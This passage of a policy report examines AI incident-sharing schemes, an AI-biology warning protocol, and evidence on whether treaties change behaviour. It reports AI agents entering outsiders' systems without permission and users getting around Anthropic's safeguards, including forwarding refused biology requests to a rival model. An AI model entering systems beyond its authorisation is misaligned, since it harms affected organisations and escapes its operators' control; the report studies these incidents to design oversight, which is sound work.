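Very little is public about what the members have exchanged. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions security flaws, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. It gives neither the number of reports nor an example of a danger that sharing prevented.

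Sharing information about weaknesses is clearly useful, because the same trick often works on several companies' models. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, complain that outside researchers often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects many, and propose a centre to pass such reports on. But a developer's own carelessness, such as leaving a test computer connected to the internet, does not clearly fit any of the forum's three categories. Four of the forum's six members had models enter outside systems in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the first company to discover the problem warned the others.

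Rival laboratories also work together directly. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both published their results, including unflattering ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

The three companies are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The authority would write rules for reporting safety incidents and could start by early 2027, but Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be covered at first (李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*).

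### A proposed clearing house

The most detailed plan of 2026 for sharing information about AI failures came from outside the leading laboratories. In August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, helped write the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

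Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that something is wrong. They would also report some near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the timetable:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| **As soon as possible** | Warns the organisations affected |
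| **Four business days** | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| **30 days** | Publishes the preliminary facts, "when appropriate" |
| **90 days** | Says what it has fixed |

A company could not excuse itself by saying that its model believed, as Anthropic's models did, that it was in a simulation. This trigger, unlike most in the American state laws, does not depend on deaths or enormous losses.

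SAFE has two large weaknesses. The first is that the draft offers no legal protection to companies that report, although its backers cite NASA's aviation system as their model. They expect the habit of sharing information about cyberattacks to be enough, and an Nvidia executive told Axios there had been "very little pushback". But that habit developed mainly in response to attacks by outsiders, and companies may be less open about damage their own products do. The second weakness is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the alliance when it launched in July (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*).

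Governments have begun to design reporting channels too. In October, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way to do so (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Later that month, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for sharing failures and near misses. The pilot would be voluntary and begin with common categories and a secure way to report, but it has no timetable (EconoTimes (2026), in *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*).

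### Would INPO's model work for AI?

INPO's system depends on a shared fate, few trade secrets, a strong regulator and common insurance. The oil industry lacks some of these conditions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission suggested that oil companies set up something like INPO. It recognised that they were more numerous than nuclear utilities, used more varied technology and had more secrets to protect, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

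The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling also warned against relying on the American Petroleum Institute. The institute wrote the industry's safety standards while lobbying against regulation, and industry officials told the commission that those standards had fallen to a level almost any company could meet. The industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute anyway. An AI body that both sets standards and lobbies could end up with similarly weak standards.

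AI developers share only some of the consequences of one another's accidents. The attack on Hugging Face brought demands for rules that would cover every leading company, but customers did not turn away from AI agents in general. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that an agent system Meta released in September quickly gained more than four million users. A developer may even profit from a rival's accident by winning its customers. By contrast, most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could not take each other's customers and lost little by helping each other.

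Trade secrets are a greater obstacle in AI for the same reason. A utility could explain how it maintained a pump without helping a competitor, but a full account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how its developer trained it. Companies can share a dangerous prompt or a faulty test setup much more safely, so a clearing house should start with those. Competition law can also make companies wary of sharing information.

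The most serious difference is probably that AI lacks a strong regulator. No American agency can close an AI developer as the NRC closed Peach Bottom. Even FINRA, which most stockbrokers must join, has a federal regulator above it. A voluntary AI body could expel a careless member, but that member could keep operating. The EU has more power, since it can fine developers that sell in Europe.

AI developers have no joint insurer either, and no law makes Google pay when OpenAI's agents cause damage. Governments could change this. If six developers had to split the cost of a $6 billion accident equally, the five that didn't cause it would each lose $1 billion, so they would want to inspect their rivals. But the careless company would also pay only $1 billion. To keep companies careful, premiums would have to rise steeply for those with poor inspection results.

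Having only a few leading companies gives AI one advantage over the oil industry. But a small group whose members know each other well may struggle to attract new ones. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups have been reluctant to join INPO. Small AI companies and developers of open models may be just as reluctant to join a group that their largest competitors founded.

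### Confidentiality and accountability

In the 1980s, the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, sued the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for safety reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had given it voluntarily. INPO said its members would be less candid if the public could read the reports. In 1992, a federal appeals court let the NRC keep them secret, reasoning that agencies might otherwise stop receiving such information.

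INPO had a good argument, but candour is useful only if companies fix what they report. Suppose an industry has 100 weaknesses. Under a confidential system, staff report 80 and companies fix half of those, or 40. If every report were public, staff might report only 30, but public pressure might get 27 of those fixed. Confidentiality does better in this example, but if companies fixed only a third of the weaknesses they reported in private, the two systems would be about equal, and below a third publicity would do better. A confidential system therefore needs someone to check the repairs, as INPO's inspectors do.

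The AI break-ins of 2026 give some support to disclosing failures publicly. Matias and Zhang observe that after OpenAI's case became known, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. A private warning might have prompted the same searches, but the public would not have learned the results. In September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). This shows that a developer can disclose failures publicly without being ruined. But OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

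Nuclear power and aviation combine confidential sharing with public disclosure. American nuclear plants must report significant events to the NRC, which publishes most of those reports. It also publishes its own performance ratings, which in 2025 put five of the country's 95 reactors in the second of five categories (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). An agency independent of both the airlines and the FAA conducts public investigations of air crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends the same separation for AI, because operators tend to suppress reports and regulators may politicise them.

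The United States has little of this public reporting for AI. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A confidential sharing group could therefore replace public reporting rather than supplement it. GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigations of the most serious cases and pilot programs that give legal protection to companies that report early.

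The Frontier Model Forum worries that companies will share less if taking part in a private exchange creates a legal duty to report. This concern is reasonable, and lawmakers can address it by basing the duty on what happened, regardless of whether the company shared it. A company whose model breaks into a hospital's computers would have to report it even if it had told its rivals nothing. Sharing a harmless near miss would create no further duty to the public. SAFE's timetable is close to this, but "when appropriate" leaves too much discretion over publication. A firmer rule would require publication within 30 days whenever a model had entered an outsider's system, with technical details withheld until others had fixed the same weakness.

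## An incident that involves both AI and biology

A company that finds a software flaw can fix it and then publish the details. This is rarely possible in biology, because a method for making a dangerous virus remains dangerous however many people know about it. Evidence of an incident that involves both AI and biology may also be split between companies that have never dealt with each other, such as an AI developer and a DNA supplier.

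### How AI changes biological risk

General models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain scientific papers, plan experiments and suggest why an experiment failed, so they might help a beginner do what experts already can. Specialised models learn from biological data to predict how molecules behave or design new ones, which might help an expert do something new.

This division is becoming less clear. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes general models that can increasingly run specialised design tools by themselves, which makes those tools usable by more people. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general model and a specialised tool may together have abilities that do not show up when developers test each one separately.

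Specialised models also have fewer safeguards. Fewer than 3% of biological AI models have any protection against misuse, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, though many of these models probably need none. Safeguards on open models are also weak because users can remove them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

### Does AI help people do laboratory work?

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But answering questions takes different skills from handling cells and equipment.

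The largest laboratory test of whether AI helps novices do biology found little effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their biological safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

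The AI group got further through most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the main series that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

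AI made a much larger difference to work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

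One explanation for the gap between these results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by practice. In support of this, participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

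Automation may reduce the need for those skills. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading models matched or beat experts on tasks that combined biology and programming, and one model used a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Scientists in Shanghai have built a laboratory where AI agents plan and run DNA experiments from a written request. People still had to prepare the materials and handle equipment failures. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that the work does not show that a novice could do anything dangerous.

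The laboratory trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Newer tests have not provided strong evidence about those later models either. The developer Reflection compared its Beam model with a rival's in a small trial, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial involved no laboratory work and its results were not statistically significant.

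### Stronger safeguards and five real cases

Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google took similar steps that summer. Anthropic has since gone further with Claude Fable 5, which restricts a wide range of dual-use research questions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In all five, the users got around the company's ban on users in certain countries. In one case, a platform serving dozens of researchers sent Claude requests for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic's filter blocked the requests, and the company later banned the accounts and told other AI developers and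 government authorities. The platform was back within days. Its developer had also set it up to forward Claude's refused requests to a competitor's model, so one company's refusal achieved little by itself.

These cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that the viruses and toxins were existing health threats that scientists had good reasons to study. He thought the secrecy might be a warning sign, or might just mean that scientists wanted the best tools. Gounder adds that no American law required Anthropic to detect the requests or publish its report.

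### Information hazards

An information hazard is a true report that could help someone cause harm. A full account of a biological incident might explain how to make a pathogen, which safeguard failed or which supplier does not check its customers. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its five cases, along with many scientific details. It also did not name the competitor's model. Naming it would have put pressure on the competitor, but could have sent other people to the same model.

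Withholding details works only if the people who need them can still get them. In 2011, two research teams made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods and share them only with people who needed them for public health. Officials could not set up a workable way to share the methods in time, which was one reason the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

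The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 10 recipients and 63% with 100. A sensible system would therefore send each recipient only the part of the report it can use.

| Recipient | What it needs | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| **Other AI developers** | Account details and how the user got around safeguards | The biology |
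| **DNA suppliers** | Who the customer is and what type of order to watch for | The conversation with the AI |
| **Health officials** | Which pathogen, and whether anyone may have it | How to get around the safeguards |
| **The public** | What happened in general terms and how the company responded | Methods, and safeguards that remain weak |

### A hypothetical case under existing rules

In a hypothetical case, an AI company in California and a DNA supplier in Germany each notice the same person on the same day.

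| Hour | AI company | DNA supplier |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | A filter blocks a user's requests for help with a dangerous virus | Knows nothing |
| **3** | A reviewer doubts the user's claim to be a vaccine researcher and closes the account | Knows nothing |
| **6** | Does not know about the order | Software flags an order from a new customer |
| **10** | Lawyers discuss whether to call the FBI | Staff ask the customer for an explanation |
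| **26** | Calls the FBI, which opens a file | The customer cancels, and staff close their file |
| **30** | Hears nothing further | Does not know that the customer has ordered from a supplier elsewhere that does not screen |

The AI company probably has no duty to tell anyone. American and European laws on AI incidents mostly require a report only if harm has happened, and a blocked request has harmed nobody. The company may warn other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, but DNA suppliers are not members. It may also call the FBI. If a communications company believes in good faith that lives are in danger, American privacy law lets it give the contents of messages to American authorities. This exception does not cover foreign authorities, and it is unclear how the law applies to chatbots.

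The supplier has no clear duty to report either. In June 2026, the EU still had no law on purchases of synthetic DNA, according to Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026). The supplier may call the German police, but its lawyers will hesitate to send a customer's name to a company in California. The supplier also has no reason to contact that company, because it does not know the customer used AI.

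The FBI could alert the German police directly or through Interpol, but it may not know that Germany is involved. If the FBI classifies the file, German health officials may never see it. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires states to keep biological weapons from terrorists, but it does not require them to pass on a warning like this one. Germany would not have to notify the World Health Organization, because a cancelled order does not meet the criteria for a disease emergency.

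### The same case under a designed protocol

The two companies need a way to compare what they know before either is sure that something is wrong. Under the protocol below, each country would run a 24-hour reporting desk.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A trained reviewer reasonably suspects that someone is seeking a dangerous pathogen without a legitimate purpose |
| **Deadline** | Two hours after the reviewer reaches that view |
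| **Recipient** | The desk in the company's own country, which alerts the other desks within an hour |
| **Minimum content** | The time, the broad type of pathogen, and coded versions of the person's email address, payment card and delivery address |
| **Protection** | No liability for an honest report, but the company still answers for its own carelessness |
| **Follow-up** | Both companies get a reply within a day, and the desks delete reports that lead nowhere after 90 days |

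The codes would let the desks see whether two reports concern the same person without first revealing a name. The case would then go as follows:

1. **Hour 3.** The AI company's reviewer becomes suspicious, which starts the clock.
2. **Hour 5.** The American desk receives the report, and it sends the codes to the other desks by hour 6.
3. **Hour 8.** The supplier's reviewer checks the flagged order and reports it to the German desk. The payment card matches.
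4. **Hour 9.** The desks exchange the name. The German desk asks the supplier to hold the order and calls the police.
5. **Hour 10.** The desks warn other suppliers to watch for the same customer.

A match is useful because suspicious requests are usually innocent. Suppose AI companies report 2,000 users a year, of whom 10 are dangerous. If half of the dangerous users and 0.5% of the others also place a suspicious DNA order, the desks will find about 15 matches, five of which will involve dangerous users. A one in three chance that a user is dangerous justifies an urgent investigation, whereas the chance based on an AI company's report alone is one in 200.

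The benefit could be much smaller, because people who study a virus often order its DNA. If 5% of the harmless users did so, the desks would find about 105 matches, still only five of them involving dangerous people. The police should therefore not treat a match as proof, and should begin by asking the customer's employer about the work.

Privacy is a serious objection to the protocol. Some governments might use it to watch foreign scientists or punish their own. Anthropic kept its researchers anonymous partly because naming them could expose them to harm. Coding the details reduces this danger, but an official could still guess a well-known email address and check whether its code matches. Independent auditors should be able to inspect the desks, and a country that misused the system should lose access.

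The protocol would also miss some dangerous people. Someone who used a different name and payment card with each company would not produce a match, and someone who ran an open model on their own computer would leave nothing for an AI company to report. A supplier outside the system could still fill the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty. The same rules could bring more suppliers into a reporting system.

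### Proposals that join the two fields

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, runs the best-known effort to bring the two fields together. NTI's *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals White Paper* (2024) describes a meeting place for AI developers, biologists, security experts and officials from richer and poorer countries. NTI has since announced that the forum launched a working group with Concordia AI, which brings in organisations from China, the EU, Britain and the United States to improve tests of AI models' biological abilities. This is valuable because few other efforts of this kind include both China and the United States. But the working group does not cover emergency warnings.

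NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that biological design tools attach a "digital fingerprint" to each design, recording who worked on it and with which tools. A DNA supplier could then check the record when an order arrived.

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require suppliers to verify customers and report suspicious orders. An open letter published by GEN, a biotechnology magazine, also calls for suppliers to keep records, which would help investigators trace an order after an incident. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used its confidential channel to develop guidance on how models should answer risky biological questions, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

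| Proposal | Whom it connects | Effect in the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| **NTI's forum** | AI developers, biologists and officials | Staff might know whom to call |
| **Digital fingerprint** | Design tools and DNA suppliers | The supplier could see who made the design, if the tool recorded it |
| **EU Biotech Act** | DNA suppliers and authorities | Germany would learn about the order but not the AI requests |
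| **Frontier Model Forum** | AI developers | Other developers could block the user, but the supplier would hear nothing |

None of these would connect the AI company's suspicion with the supplier's. The Paris Call's promise of rapid alerts could provide a political basis for connecting them, but its signatories have not agreed on how the alerts would work.

### One system or two

A single system for AI and biology would receive every report, so nobody would have to decide which field an incident belonged to. Its staff could see both the AI and the biological sides of a case like the hypothetical one. With separate systems, a warning can be missed at either desk. If the AI desk recognises a biological danger 80% of the time and the biology desk acts on 80% of the warnings it receives, only 64% of cases lead to action.

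Most incidents involve only one field. Responding to an AI agent that breaks into a company's computers takes cybersecurity experts, while responding to a laboratory infection takes doctors. A combined system would give more people access to sensitive reports from both fields, and a dispute over one field could delay work on the other. The countries involved also differ. The United States has left the World Health Organization but has agreed to set up an AI channel with China, and it would be unwise to delay that channel until there is agreement on disease reporting.

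*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that countries need working national systems for detecting and classifying AI incidents before they can link those systems. This favours separate systems for AI and disease, since many countries already have an office for disease emergencies and could add one for AI. But countries should not wait until every national system is complete before linking any of them. Two or three countries with large AI and DNA industries could start with the coded messages described above.

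Two linked systems therefore seem the better choice, as long as the link is automatic. Any AI report that mentions a pathogen should go to both desks, and so should any suspicious DNA order that shows signs of AI use. If every report reached the biology desk this way, the share of cases that got through in the example would rise from 64% to 80%. The two desks would also need regular joint exercises, some outside office hours.

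## How far past agreements changed behaviour

A party complies with an agreement when it does what the agreement says, but the agreement has an effect only if the party would otherwise have behaved differently. A landlocked country with no navy complies with a ban on submarines, but the ban doesn't change its behaviour. A treaty that almost every state obeys may therefore be a poor model for AI or biotechnology.

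To measure an effect, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the agreement. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which took effect in 2005, recommends taxes and advertising bans that reduce smoking where governments carry them out. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examined whether adopting the treaty itself helped, and found no sign that worldwide cigarette consumption fell faster afterwards.

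### The selection problem

In the early 1990s, the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and others argued that states obey most treaties even without penalties. They blamed most violations on vague texts, weak governments and unexpected economic or social change. They recommended help with compliance, transparency and better ways to settle disputes, and saw little role for punishment.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require little change. They gave the analogy of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, when the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

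A treaty is "deep" if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done anyway. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits but make cheating more tempting. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a while. A 5% cut in tariffs holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but Nordhaus's climate club had the same pattern.

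The early agreements to limit American and Soviet nuclear missiles mostly required little change from what the two countries would have done anyway. A 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time, and the Soviet Union was allowed to finish those it had started. Its 1979 successor would have let the two arsenals grow by 50–70%. The 1987 and 1991 treaties made real cuts, but Downs and colleagues doubt that they show what states will do without enforcement, because the Soviet Union was changing so much that nobody can say what it would have built without them.

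The naval treaty of 1922 required larger changes in behaviour, and several governments cheated. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over a 33,000-ton limit. The treaty still slowed the race to build battleships, so a demanding agreement that some governments break can achieve more than a modest one that they all obey.

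Trade rules became more demanding and better enforced at the same time. Under the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, made approval of retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues think states would not have accepted the more demanding rules without stronger enforcement. But enforcement lasts only while powerful members support it. The United States began blocking the appointment of appeal judges in 2017, and the organization has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019.

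### Treaties as habits and institutions

People with more confidence in treaties reply that making a commitment can change a state. Governments assign officials to collect data and answer other governments' questions, companies invest on the assumption that the rule will last, and courts and campaigners can cite it. Breaking the rule then becomes harder than it was at signing. A treaty with modest requirements can also be a first step towards a more demanding one.

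*Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) describes how this view regained ground after decades in which most scholars of international relations paid little attention to law. Simmons later tested it on an International Monetary Fund rule under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade, and found that countries that had accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that countries tended to accept the rule when they were already able and willing to follow it, and that most of the effect disappeared once she accounted for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries that had and had not accepted the rule, and still found an effect.

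The argument about habits is most convincing for easy, frequent duties, such as sharing test results or sending routine notices. It is much less convincing for a pause in AI development, where a company or state could gain a lot by breaking its promise once.

### A synthesis of 224 studies

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published the broadest test of treaties in 2022. They searched 11 databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 had enough detail to be combined statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties (Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*).

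Researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no measurable effect on average for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour, while the GATT, a trade agreement, was associated with less.

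The researchers also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty. The results below are for treaties outside trade and finance.

| Feature | What it does | Linked to larger effects? |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcement** | Imposes a penalty, such as a fine or expulsion | Yes |
| **Complaints** | Lets someone report a violation | No |
| **Oversight** | Gives a body the job of following compliance | No |
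| **Transparency** | Requires states to share information | No |

Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to work better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone accepts it. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without a formal enforcement mechanism, probably partly because a country can punish a broken trade promise by raising its own tariffs, whatever the treaty says. Drabek and Iwasaki combined 1,099 estimates from 41 studies and also found that investment and trade treaties were associated with more foreign investment. But countries that want foreign investors may also do other things to attract them, which could explain part of the association.

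*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, which the team published in advance, set out the plan to compare policy fields and enforcement mechanisms. This makes it less likely that the team searched the data for a striking result. But the findings have several weaknesses.

The researchers converted each result into a z-statistic to compare outcomes as different as trade and torture. A z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty estimated to cut pollution by 2% with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points scores 4, while one estimated to cut it by 20% with a standard error of 10 points scores only 2. The scores are therefore a better guide to the strength of the evidence for an effect than to its size. Trade may score well partly because customs offices produce so much good data.

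A treaty with little effect on average can still work in some places. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons found that human rights treaties helped most in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships, where citizens had both a reason to use the treaty and some freedom to do so. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, acknowledge that researchers have not studied some treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit.

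The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because states may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. It gives little guidance on which penalties to choose, either. Demena and van Bergeijk (2025) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of Determinants of Success and Failure of Economic Sanctions* that, after almost four decades of research, scholars still disagree about what makes economic sanctions succeed.

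Even so, the synthesis is a reason for caution about AI agreements that rely on transparency alone, as the Paris Call largely does. It gives less reason to doubt emergency warnings, because a hospital that learns how to block an AI agent benefits immediately, even if nobody punishes the agent's developer.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop the spread of nuclear weapons?

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Supporters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, often give it much of the credit for the smaller number.

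The size of this success depends on which forecast is used for comparison. In a 1963 memo described by Knox and Squassoni (2021), the Pentagon predicted only eight new nuclear states, for a total of twelve. The world has between six and 16 fewer nuclear states than Kennedy warned of, but three fewer than the Pentagon predicted. The Pentagon also expected cost and a lack of military need to hold many countries back, and neither depends on a treaty.

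Comparing members with non-members does not show whether a treaty changed behaviour either. Suppose 80 states have no interest in a bomb and 20 want one. All 80 join the treaty, along with 10 of the 20. Half of the states that want a bomb then try to build one, and the share is the same for members and non-members. That makes 5 of the 90 members, or about 6%, and 5 of the 10 non-members, or 50%. The treaty seems to cut the rate by a factor of nine, although in this example it has no effect.

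A researcher who could see which states wanted a bomb would compare only those 20, find a rate of 50% both inside and outside the treaty, and discover the mistake. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get close to this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They worked in three steps:

1. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, and used its characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the NPT.
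2. They matched cases that looked very similar, except that one country had joined and the other had not.
3. They compared how often the matched countries pursued or acquired nuclear weapons.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* estimated that a country's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and 1.14% inside it. Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed 13 earlier quantitative studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

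Sceptics answer that matching accounts only for what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. Nuclear programmes are also secret and rare, so a new document about one country can change the results. CSIS concludes that statistics may be unable to settle the question, but considers this study the most credible answer so far. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need a fairly strong effect to reverse their finding.

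Individual cases suggest that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty helped, mostly by making other forms of pressure more effective. Inspections exposed parts of the North Korean and Iranian programmes, which gave other governments grounds for sanctions. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first nuclear test.

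But much of the NPT's apparent effect came from pressure by great powers. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it had a secret weapons programme, and gave up a French plant for separating plutonium the next year under American pressure. Coe and Vaynman have argued that the United States and the Soviet Union in effect colluded to keep their own allies from getting nuclear weapons. Studies that credit the treaty may therefore be measuring the effect of this pressure as well. An AI treaty without support from the United States and China would not have such pressure behind it.

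The treaty's members often fail to agree on anything new. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran, and that those of 2015 and 2022 failed over other regional disputes. Inspections continue regardless because standing legal duties require them.

### The treaty that saved the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest example of a global agreement that controlled a dangerous technology. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. The Protocol at first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Members later agreed to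 phase them out completely by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it originally controlled has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Downs and colleagues used the Montreal Protocol as an example of a shallow treaty, citing economists who thought it had mainly written down cuts that producers were already willing to make. A 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency gives this some support. It put the cost of the cuts to the United States at about $21 billion. The long-term benefits, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, would be about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. By this estimate, the United States, the largest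 producer, would gain from making the cuts whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

This criticism fits the first few years in rich countries much better than what followed. China and India stayed out in 1987, when their use of CFCs was growing. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after richer members had agreed to pay for the change. It is hard to believe that they would have stopped making CFCs by 2010 without the treaty. Three conditions helped:

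- **Trade limits.** Members banned imports of CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also restricted products that contained CFCs, so a country that exported refrigerators had a strong reason to join.
- **Money.** A fund that members set up in 1990 has provided more than $4 billion to help developing countries replace the chemicals.
- **Substitutes.** DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, so regulation gave it a new market.

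The substitutes were not perfect. Many of them turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to reduce those too.

When countries missed their deadlines, members combined help with pressure. Russia was still making CFCs after 1996, so other members restricted its exports and donors paid to close its factories. Production ended in 2000. The Chayeses' approach worked well here, but it was backed by penalties.

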